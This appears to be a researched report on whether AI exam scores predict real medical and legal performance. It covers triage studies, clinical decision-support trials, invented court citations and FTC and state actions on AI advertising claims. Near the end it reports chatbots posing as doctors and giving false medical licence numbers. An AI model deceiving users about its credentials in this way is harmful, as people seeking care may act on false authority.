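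OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within seven weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it did not recommend an emergency department in 52% of the emergency cases. The test used 60 cases written by the researchers rather than real patients. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses.

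The 52% comes from 33 failures in 64 responses, all about two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such mistakes. Across both sets, it missed 17% of emergencies. The 52% is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, but it does show a serious weakness with illnesses that are about to get worse.

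The results for suicidal patients were at least as worrying. A banner offering crisis help appeared in only four of 14 versions of these cases, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will use it to decide where to seek care anyway.

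The test was also artificial in some of the ways an exam is. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much these constraints affected the results. Their co-author Enrico Coiera had reviewed Babylon's exam claim in 2018. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where the team works, so they gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

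On the four emergency cases, the share of responses that recommended too little care depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Too little care |
| --- | --- |
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer by letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer in the model's own words | 50% |

In the researchers' earlier experiment with a different asthma case, models did better when they could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. With the original cases, free answers scored worse, largely because of the grading. Every free answer that counted as too little care had told the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders put in the "24 to 48 hours" category. Many free answers also told the patient to check something first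 and go to hospital if it was abnormal, and a test with a single message can't show what would happen next.

These results make the 52% look unstable, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested it. Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 8% of high-risk responses, and Grok 4.1 did so in 22%.

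Some evidence comes from real users of AI triage tools, not all of which are chatbots like ChatGPT. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that 2% to 17% of assessments recommended too little care, depending on the study and its definition. No study attributed a serious adverse event to the AI.

### AI support for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its software includes AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes as they write them. A green signal means no concerns, a yellow one marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red one interrupts the clinician until they acknowledge it. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual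 sound in a baby's heart and credits the tool with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to say they weren't feeling better (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without).

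The study came from Penda and OpenAI, so both the clinics and the model's developer had an interest in the result. The doctors who looked for errors worked from the written notes. Because the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care.

A mostly different team, led by researchers in Kenya and funded by the Gates Foundation, then tested the tool in a randomized trial. The team assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

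Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI-group patients, while another contributed 24 control patients and 329 AI-group patients.

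The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but too small to detect a modest improvement. A panel of doctors did judge the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans to be better, with odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times higher. The panel was again judging written records, so the same doubt applies here as to the earlier study.

The clinicians, like the Oxford participants, often failed to use good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified 72% of the time.

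### Different evidence for patients and clinicians

The Oxford trial tested GPT-4o among other models, and the tool in Nairobi used a later release of it. The Nairobi tool improved clinicians' written treatment plans, but GPT-4o did not help the public choose the right care in the Oxford trial. No exam score for GPT-4o could have predicted both results, because the difference came from who was using it and how.

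A clinician examines the patient, knows which findings to record and can reject bad advice. About 4% of the red alerts in Nairobi were at least somewhat unsafe, which may be tolerable if clinicians recognize them. Studies of such a tool should therefore compare clinicians with and without it, and measure how often they act on good advice and reject bad advice. Showing that patients end up healthier is much harder. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

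A chatbot for patients has no clinician to catch its mistakes, and participants in the Oxford trial could barely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. The developer of such a chatbot needs to test it with people who have no medical training, let them describe the problem in their own words, and record what they decide to do. It should compare those decisions with the ones people make using whatever they would have used without the chatbot. The test should also cover many kinds of emergency, since a chatbot that recognizes every stroke can still tell someone with a worsening asthma attack to stay home.

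## Legal work compared with the bar exam

The bar exam tests whether candidates know the law and can apply it to facts the examiner provides. Practising lawyers also have to find the law, work out which facts matter and file documents that a judge will accept. GPT-4 passed the exam in 2023, though its percentile is disputed. Since then, models have done very well when law professors compared short answers to students' questions. They have done worse on longer legal documents, but those tests used older models. Courts have also found invented material in many filings.

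### Law professors and students' questions

The best result for the models comes from first-year contracts courses. Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had 16 American law professors compare short answers written by other professors with those written by AI. The professors preferred the AI's answer in 75% of 2,918 comparisons.

Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a blog post about the paper, describes the comparison. Professors who all taught from the same casebook, a collection of court decisions and notes, wrote questions like the ones students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Some were about what a case or rule says, some posed an imaginary dispute, and some were about policy. The professors then wrote brief answers to their colleagues' questions, mostly without looking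 anything up. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same 40 questions. NotebookLM works from documents that the user supplies, in this case the casebook.

The researchers removed the names, matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, and showed the professors the answers in pairs. Each professor chose the answer they would rather give a student, and could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. Each of the 16 professors chose the AI answer in at least 56% of comparisons.

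Individual professors' results varied widely around the averages. The best professor did about as well as the AI, winning 51% of their comparisons, and another won 3%. Professors judged 12% of their colleagues' answers harmful, compared with 3.5% of the AI's, but the rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to 40%.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the bar exam makes language models look more capable than they are because it gives so much weight to knowledge of the law. Gemini won 77% of comparisons on recall of cases and statutes, and 74% on the imaginary disputes, where the professors had to apply a rule to new facts. If knowledge were the models' only advantage here, their lead should have shrunk more on the disputes. Good style doesn't seem to account for the lead either. The researchers measured features such as clarity, structure and confidence of tone, and the AI won more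 often than those features predicted.

Access to the casebook made no visible difference. NotebookLM, which had the book, won 74.8% of its comparisons, and Gemini, which didn't, won 75.9%. With roughly 1,460 comparisons each, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### Why this is closer to teaching than to practice

The professors graded short answers to clear questions. A client usually brings a problem rather than a clear question, and may leave out the fact that decides the case, as participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms. A lawyer would also look up the law before advising anyone, which the professors mostly didn't do. The comparison is fair to the professors as teachers in office hours, but it is weak evidence of how their considered legal advice would compare with a model's.

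Stanford Law School's own headline, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, doesn't mention any of these limits. In the more careful article below it, Nyarko says that the team is "not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors" and that how to use them to improve learning is still an open question. The ABA Journal kept to the narrower claim in its headline, *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

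Unlike the graders of GPT-4's bar exam essays, the professors didn't know which answers came from AI, so the study gives better evidence that models can explain and apply contract law. But it tested much the same skill as the essays, so it gives almost no evidence about the parts of legal work that the bar exam doesn't cover.

The study by Nyarko and colleagues also has little direct evidence on the models of late 2026. To rank more systems, they used another language model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge, after checking that its choices matched the professors' majority votes. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, ahead of ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every AI system beat the professors' average. The order of the top three is uncertain because AI judges tend to favour longer answers and models from their own family.

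### What the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca believed

Candidates can pass the bar exam without searching for court decisions. They write the essays from memory, and the performance tests include the necessary legal materials. A model that invents court decisions could therefore still pass.

The best-known example of invented decisions is Mata v. Avianca, a suit over a metal serving cart that allegedly hit a passenger's knee. The airline argued that the passenger had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue the point and then to supply supporting cases, according to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document and filed it on 1 March 2023, having checked the style but not read any of the cases.

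Six of the decisions didn't exist. One of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, named real judges and had a plausible docket number, but Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The decision first described a claim over a man's death, then a claim by a different man who had been denied boarding, and it broke off without a conclusion.

Schwartz, who had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, testified that he had "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". When he couldn't find Varghese anywhere else, he thought it was unpublished or hard to get. In *Memorandum of Law*, the brief defending him, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023) added that he remembered several articles praising AI tools for professional work, including at law firms. They argued that his ignorance was understandable given the favourable coverage and the vague warnings on ChatGPT's website.

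Judge Castel rejected part of Schwartz's account, the claim that until the court's order of 4 May he still couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. By then Schwartz had read the airline's brief saying that the cases couldn't be found, knew that the court couldn't find them either, and had himself failed to find one of them, Varghese. Castel concluded that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through conscious avoidance and misleading statements. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem when the airline first raised it.

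None of this shows that exam headlines misled Schwartz. GPT-4's result can't have prompted the original research, because OpenAI announced it 13 days after the filing. At the time of the filing, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which scored far too low to pass the same exam, so Mata is not a case of a model passing the bar and then failing at legal work.

Schwartz misunderstood what kind of tool he was using, which is also different from overrating a capable assistant. A search engine that finds no matching case returns nothing, or something irrelevant, while a language model can produce a convincing case that doesn't exist. He couldn't have learned about this difference from an exam score, whether high or low.

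### How many filings contain invented material

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a much smaller British count that includes suspected cases, reached its hundredth in October.

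Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually fake citations but sometimes other arguments. Its total can't be used to calculate how often AI gets the law wrong, because the database leaves out errors that nobody noticed and filings in which AI made no errors.

The numbers fell during 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
| --- | --- |
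| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

At the pace of its first 54 days, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, though the final number may be higher if some recent cases haven't reached Charlotin yet. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases.

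The fall is more impressive because lawyers' use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer incidents despite more use suggest that each use has become less likely to put a fake case before a judge. Some of this improvement may come from lawyers learning to check AI's work rather than from better models.

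Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. This matters when interpreting a model's exam pass because a lawyer who uses the model has the training to recognize a bad argument and access to a legal database for checking citations. Someone without a lawyer may have neither, and relies on the model for the same knowledge they would need to check its answers.

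Fake citations are also the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can look up whether a case exists, while a false description of a real case takes longer to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute over legal fees in Delaware in which one side's lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. If errors like these are replacing fake citations, a drop in the number of fake citations overstates the improvement.

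### Tests of research and drafting

Several companies sell legal research tools that are supposed to prevent invented cases. The tools search a collection of legal documents and then have a model write an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The products included Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from two of the main suppliers of legal databases. The products and the models behind them have changed since, so these rates are probably too high for late 2026.

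The Polish study *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any of the evidence so far to testing the same models on both legal knowledge and a professional's task. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over government contracts. The exam has a knowledge test of 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part, in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment. The models were given a search system built on Polish procurement law.

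The models got satisfactory scores on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part. They cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued weakly. The official examining committee graded the answers, so the main doubt about GPT-4's bar exam essays does not apply here. The exam also sets a higher standard than a bar exam. Candidates must already have passed a professional legal exam and have at least five years' experience, and in 2025 they competed for 13 posts.

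The researchers had practised on five past exams, with encouraging results. They also had language models grade the written judgments, and those grades often differed from the committee's. A developer who relied on an AI grader could therefore have misjudged how well the models did. This is also a reason to be cautious about Llama-4 Maverick's ranking in the Stanford study, although short answers are probably easier to grade than a full judgment.

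Karp and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the national bar exam but did badly at drafting a petition. Specialists found the models' work incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient. In India, *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) left drafting out of its comparison because of the strict rules on form. Its one trial draft had so many formal defects that it was "not evaluable". One draft is very little evidence, and a wrong layout, which a template might fix, is easier to correct than weak reasoning in a judgment.

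All these drafting results come from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better. It is hard to say how much better, partly because lawyers don't grade drafting very consistently. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reviews an experiment called JudgmentBench, in which practising attorneys graded answers to 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a benchmark based on work at large law firms. The researchers had prompted a model to write the answers at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared two answers at a time, they put the levels in almost perfect order. When they scored each answer against a list of criteria, their scores barely reflected the levels. The two methods differed in the same way when GPT-5.4 did the grading.

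This supports the Stanford researchers' choice of side-by-side comparisons. But such a comparison only identifies the better of two answers, and both might be too poor to file. The experiment may also have made comparison look easier than it is, because each step down in quality affected every aspect of an answer at once. With real drafts, one may spot an issue that the other misses and still be worse written, and a list of criteria is meant to catch such differences.

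Professional training evidently isn't much of an advantage on some tasks that sound legal, so saying that a model did better than lawyers can be a modest claim. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people and models tried to predict a hidden term of a contract from the rest of the text. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time, and law students did only slightly better than people with no legal training. In one part of the study, models outperformed the lawyers but only matched the students and lay readers.

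Set beside the bar exam, the evidence covers these skills:

| Evidence | Closest part of the bar exam | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford contracts questions | Essays | Explaining the law to a learner |
| Polish knowledge test | Multiple-choice questions | Specialist procurement law |
| Polish written judgment | Performance tests | Deciding a dispute and citing the right provisions |
| Hidden contract terms | None | Predicting what the parties agreed |
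| Legal research products | None | Finding real authorities |
| Invented cases in filings | None | Checking sources before relying on them |

The models did best on the tasks most like the bar exam's essays and multiple-choice questions. Their clearest failures were in finding and citing law, which the exam hardly tests. The Polish models did well on the knowledge questions but failed the written part, so their scores on the questions were a poor guide to their drafting. The study tested only three models, too few to show whether better scores on one part generally go with better results on the other.

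### What the public thinks of legal AI

People distinguish between uses of legal AI. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed a representative sample of 488 Germans about two uses, legal consultation and mediation. In consultation, someone describes a dispute to a chatbot, asks about their options and perhaps has it draft a complaint. In mediation, an AI system reads both sides' documents and proposes a settlement. The European Union's AI Act classifies mediation, but not consultation, as a high-risk use, which has stricter testing requirements.

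The respondents named a wide range of risks and benefits for both uses and weighed them against each other. For instance, cheaper advice could help people who can't afford a lawyer, but they could also lose a case by relying on wrong information.

Earlier surveys that Kieslich and colleagues review found more resistance to AI in the courts. In a representative German study of 71 uses of AI, people rated using it to decide legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit. Other surveys in Germany and the Netherlands also found low approval for AI in the legal system. These answers are about letting AI make decisions, so they don't show whether someone with a legal problem would refuse a chatbot's advice, and the self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database evidently accepted it.

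Public doubts may also concern things that no bar exam measures. Researchers have worried that AI could make legal decisions more biased, or ignore the emotions and circumstances that a human judge would consider. A higher exam score gives someone who shares that worry little reason to change their mind. Someone who only wants to know whether a landlord can keep a deposit might find the score more persuasive, although it doesn't show whether the model will prompt them for the state they live in.

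## DoNotPay and the law on claims of professional ability

DoNotPay sold help with legal problems by subscription and called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, charged the company with claiming abilities it had never tested. The case shows what evidence an American regulator expects before a company compares its software to a professional, a comparison that exam announcements often encourage. The charges didn't involve a bar exam score.

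### What DoNotPay claimed

General members paid $36 every two months, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. DoNotPay told them they could "sue anyone at the press of a button" and offered them "ironclad" demand letters and contracts tailored to their needs. Its website quoted the Los Angeles Times as calling the robot's abilities "astonishingly similar" to what human lawyers do. The quotation came from an opinion piece that a high school student posted on a website where the newspaper lets young people publish their writing.

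Someone who wanted to sue over an assault could use a feature called Sue Now. The chatbot asked only for a short phrase describing the incident. If the customer then added a question or concern, the chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply about saving their personal details. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court.

The FTC's first count concerned the claim that the service worked like a human lawyer. The agency said the advertising implied that DoNotPay applied the law to each customer's situation, used legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed deadlines, and could find and help fix legal violations on business websites.

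The second count concerned claims that the FTC considered plainly false. DoNotPay had said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. It had also advertised features, such as customized leases, that weren't available.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It said that employees had not checked the accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had not hired any lawyers to do so. The FTC mentioned customers who had received documents unfit for use, but it gave no error rate. The first count didn't require one, because it charged that the claims were false, misleading or unsupported when DoNotPay made them. A company that says its product works like a lawyer without having tested it can break the rule against unsupported claims even if the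 product turns out to be good.

### What the final order requires

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to approve a final order against DoNotPay (FTC, 2025). DoNotPay agreed to the order without admitting or denying the charges, so no court ruled on them, and the terms don't bind other AI companies.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, about what 900 general members would pay in a year. DoNotPay also had to email everyone it could identify who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It had to tell them that the FTC considered some of its advertising false or unsupported, and that it could no longer advertise, without sufficient evidence, that it acted like a real lawyer.

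The restriction also covers professional services outside law. Without evidence, DoNotPay may not claim that a product performs any professional service the way a professional in the field would, or make other claims about how well such a product works. The order's examples include medical and psychological services, so the rule would apply to a DoNotPay medical chatbot.

The order also defines the evidence as tests, studies or similar work based on the expertise of professionals in the area. Qualified people must have carried out this work objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate. DoNotPay must keep the evidence for five years after it last makes a claim, along with any tests or complaints that cast doubt on the claim. If it ran an exam fifty times and advertised the one perfect score, it would have to keep the other 49 results, though it wouldn't have to publish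 them.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC for stricter terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after release. The FTC (2025) refused both requests because the terms already required DoNotPay to have evidence before making a claim. The company can therefore leave a product untested as long as it doesn't make claims that require testing.

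### The legal standard

The FTC set out its general approach in two policy statements from the 1980s, one on deception and one on the evidence advertisers need for their claims. Applying them to an advertisement takes three steps.

The FTC starts with what a reasonable consumer would take the advertisement to mean from its overall impression, including what it implies (FTC, 1983). A company isn't responsible for every silly misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and misleading "a significant minority" is enough. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

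DoNotPay's page about assault shows how an advertisement can imply a claim. The company warned readers about filing deadlines, limits on compensation and the risk of suing in the wrong state, then told them it was easier to have DoNotPay's "expertise" on their side. A reader could reasonably conclude that the service would check for these problems.

The claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about health, safety or a product's main features are material. A claim that a service can do a lawyer's work is clearly material to someone about to use it instead of a lawyer.

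Finally, the company must have had a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. According to the FTC (1984), the evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. A company that says "tests prove" something must have at least the tests it describes. If it gathers the evidence later, the FTC may decide not to bring a case, but the company still broke the law by making the claim without a reasonable basis.

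### Two claims about the same model

The DoNotPay case didn't settle how this standard applies to exam scores, so what follows is analysis. Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot and wants to use one of two sentences:

- "Our model scored 90% on these questions."
- "Our model performs like a doctor."

Taken literally, the first sentence describes a test result, so to support it the company needs the questions, the model's answers and a defensible way of marking them. It also has to describe the test accurately. If it counted an answer as right whenever the correct diagnosis was among three suggestions, as Babylon did, "scored 90%" would probably mislead readers who assumed one answer per question.

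The second sentence is about a doctor's job, and an exam score doesn't support it because the exam leaves out most of what doctors do with patients. To support it, the company would need to compare the model with doctors on the work it expects customers to use the model for. The study in which o1 diagnosed emergency patients more accurately than two doctors could support a narrower claim about diagnosis from written records, at least for that model, but not one about examining patients or following up their treatment.

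The FTC generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and the company might argue that "like a doctor" is one. But the agency rejected this defense from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". "Performs like a doctor" is more specific, and people may act on it when they are ill.

### How a true score can mislead

The first sentence can also imply the second. The FTC's statement on deception cites a case about the mouthwash Listerine. The label said that Listerine killed germs "by millions on contact" directly before mentioning colds and sore throats. The FTC found that putting the two statements together implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

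A chatbot's website could do the same by printing "90% on the medical licensing exam" above a box inviting patients to describe their symptoms. The score might be accurate, but some patients would reasonably conclude that the chatbot could assess them about as well as a doctor who had passed the exam. The company would then need evidence for that claim too. In the Oxford trial, the models' exam scores were a poor guide to how well their users did, so the score probably wouldn't be enough.

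The same sentence might be acceptable in an advertisement aimed at doctors. The FTC judges advertising targeted at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Doctors have taken the exam and know what it doesn't test, so OpenEvidence would have a better defense for advertising a score to them than to patients.

A caveat helps only if people are likely to notice and understand it. The FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. Babylon's disclaimer about diagnosis, for example, was in a footnote. Under the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a factually correct statement can also count as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer.

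The FTC can use consumer surveys to show that readers conclude from an exam score that a chatbot could do a doctor's work. The experiments on human projection make this plausible, but they mostly report average expectations. A survey for a legal case would need to show how many people drew that conclusion, since a significant minority would be enough.

### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

DoNotPay had little or no testing behind its main claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, advertised a specific figure for its AI, a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, but the Texas attorney general disputed its accuracy. A hallucination here is a wrong or misleading output. At least four major hospitals were using the AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment for staff, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024).

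The Texas attorney general found that Pieces's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The company settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. In The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it believed it had stated the rate accurately.

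A rate this low takes a great deal of checking to establish. If reviewers examine *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000 only when

0.99999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be about 300,000.

The rate also depends on what the company counts. If one of the 20 statements in a summary is severely wrong, the error rate is 5% by statement but 100% by summary. Someone also has to decide which errors are severe.

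According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement requires that for five years, whenever Pieces advertises such a measurement, it either disclose what the measurement means and how it calculated the result or have an independent auditor confirm the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and harmful uses.

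These terms bind only Pieces, but they would suit exam scores. Under them, OpenEvidence would have had to explain how it calculated its perfect score in 2025, which presumably means giving the number of questions and any exclusions. But disclosure would not show whether the score predicted clinical performance. Pieces had at least tried to measure errors in the work its product did for hospitals, whereas connecting an exam score to such work takes a further argument.

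### Titles that imply a licence

A company can also suggest professional ability through a title. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), California already prohibited people and corporations from falsely presenting themselves as medical professionals. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), approved by the governor on 11 October 2025, makes clear that the rules on wording that falsely implies a health care licence also apply to companies that develop or deploy AI.

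The rule covers a product's "advertising or functionality", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), so a company could break it through what its chatbot tells users even if its advertisements complied. State licensing boards can take legal action against the developer or deployer, according to another legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 489* (2025).

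The rule is about having a licence, not about ability, so better test results are no defence to a charge of this kind. A chatbot that outperformed every doctor in California still couldn't claim to be a licensed physician. The claim "scored 90% on the medical licensing exam" is probably outside the rule, since passing the exam is only one requirement for a licence. A company that also called its product "your licensed AI doctor" would be at much greater legal risk. The law is about health care, so it wouldn't have applied to the phrase "robot lawyer".

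In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users chat with invented characters, over chatbots posing as licensed professionals. The next month, White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that chatbots on five other sites had given a journalist false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. The journalist had chosen a doctor character or, where necessary, written a description to create one, so some of these chatbots were playing an assigned role. But a false licence number could still convince someone who took the advice seriously.

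Other laws restrict what a chatbot does for users, so a developer can't satisfy them just by describing its exam results accurately. Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

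### Would strict rules discourage publication?

A developer that publishes a score takes a legal risk, because readers may infer more from it than the developer can prove. Calling a product "revolutionary" without publishing numbers is less risky, since the FTC rarely pursues vague praise. Strict rules could therefore push companies towards claims that nobody can check, which would be a loss. Coiera could identify the flaws in Babylon's tests because Babylon had published a paper about them, while OpenEvidence's 2025 announcement gave outsiders much less to examine.

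Companies may also have no agreed standard to follow. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital patients' care. Without one, a company has to create its own measure and may later have to defend it to a regulator.

A company can publish a score without implying that its product does a professional's job. It could write, for example, "The model answered 90% of 300 text-only practice questions correctly. We have not tested it with patients." Both sentences are easy to support if they are true, and the second makes it much less reasonable to conclude that the model can do a professional's job. A company with its own measure of errors can also explain that measure, which takes little extra effort once it has done the work.

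The FTC's approach also leaves room for truthful claims. When deciding how much evidence is reasonable, the agency weighs the cost of testing and the benefits of a truthful claim, and it says it will challenge only reasonable interpretations of advertising. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) supported the DoNotPay complaint as an ordinary case about honest business. Ferguson doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a more limited one.

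This reply answers the objection to current American rules, under which DoNotPay got into trouble for claims it hadn't tested. It would be a weaker answer if the law required clinical trials before a company could publish any medical exam score. Such a law would suppress accurate results as well as misleading ones and make it harder for researchers to learn whether exam scores predict anything about clinical work. A narrower rule could require trials only for claims about clinical performance and leave companies free to report exam scores, as long as they described the tests clearly.

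## Newer ways of reporting what a model can do, and their effect on users

OpenAI promoted GPT-4 in 2023 with its bar exam score. The company's announcements in late 2026 use other tests, many of them closer to professional work. These tests address some of the objections to exam scores but have their own weaknesses. It is also far from certain that better test results lead users to trust a model more appropriately, because the few experiments on this have found small or mixed effects.

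### What OpenAI publishes now

OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) promotes a product for lawyers with headline results from benchmarks of legal work rather than a bar exam score. The product ranked first on Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, and scored highly on two others, one for writing briefs and one for legal research. The older models in the Polish and Brazilian tests did badly at finding law and writing with it. Commercial interests remain, however. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, helped develop the brief-writing benchmark, and OpenAI's start-up fund was an early investor in Harvey.

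Other tests have also replaced medical exams in OpenAI's system cards, the documents in which it reports safety tests of a new model. The health chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one part on HealthBench and another on mental health conversations with simulated users. Two updates from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), add a benchmark called MentalHealthBench.

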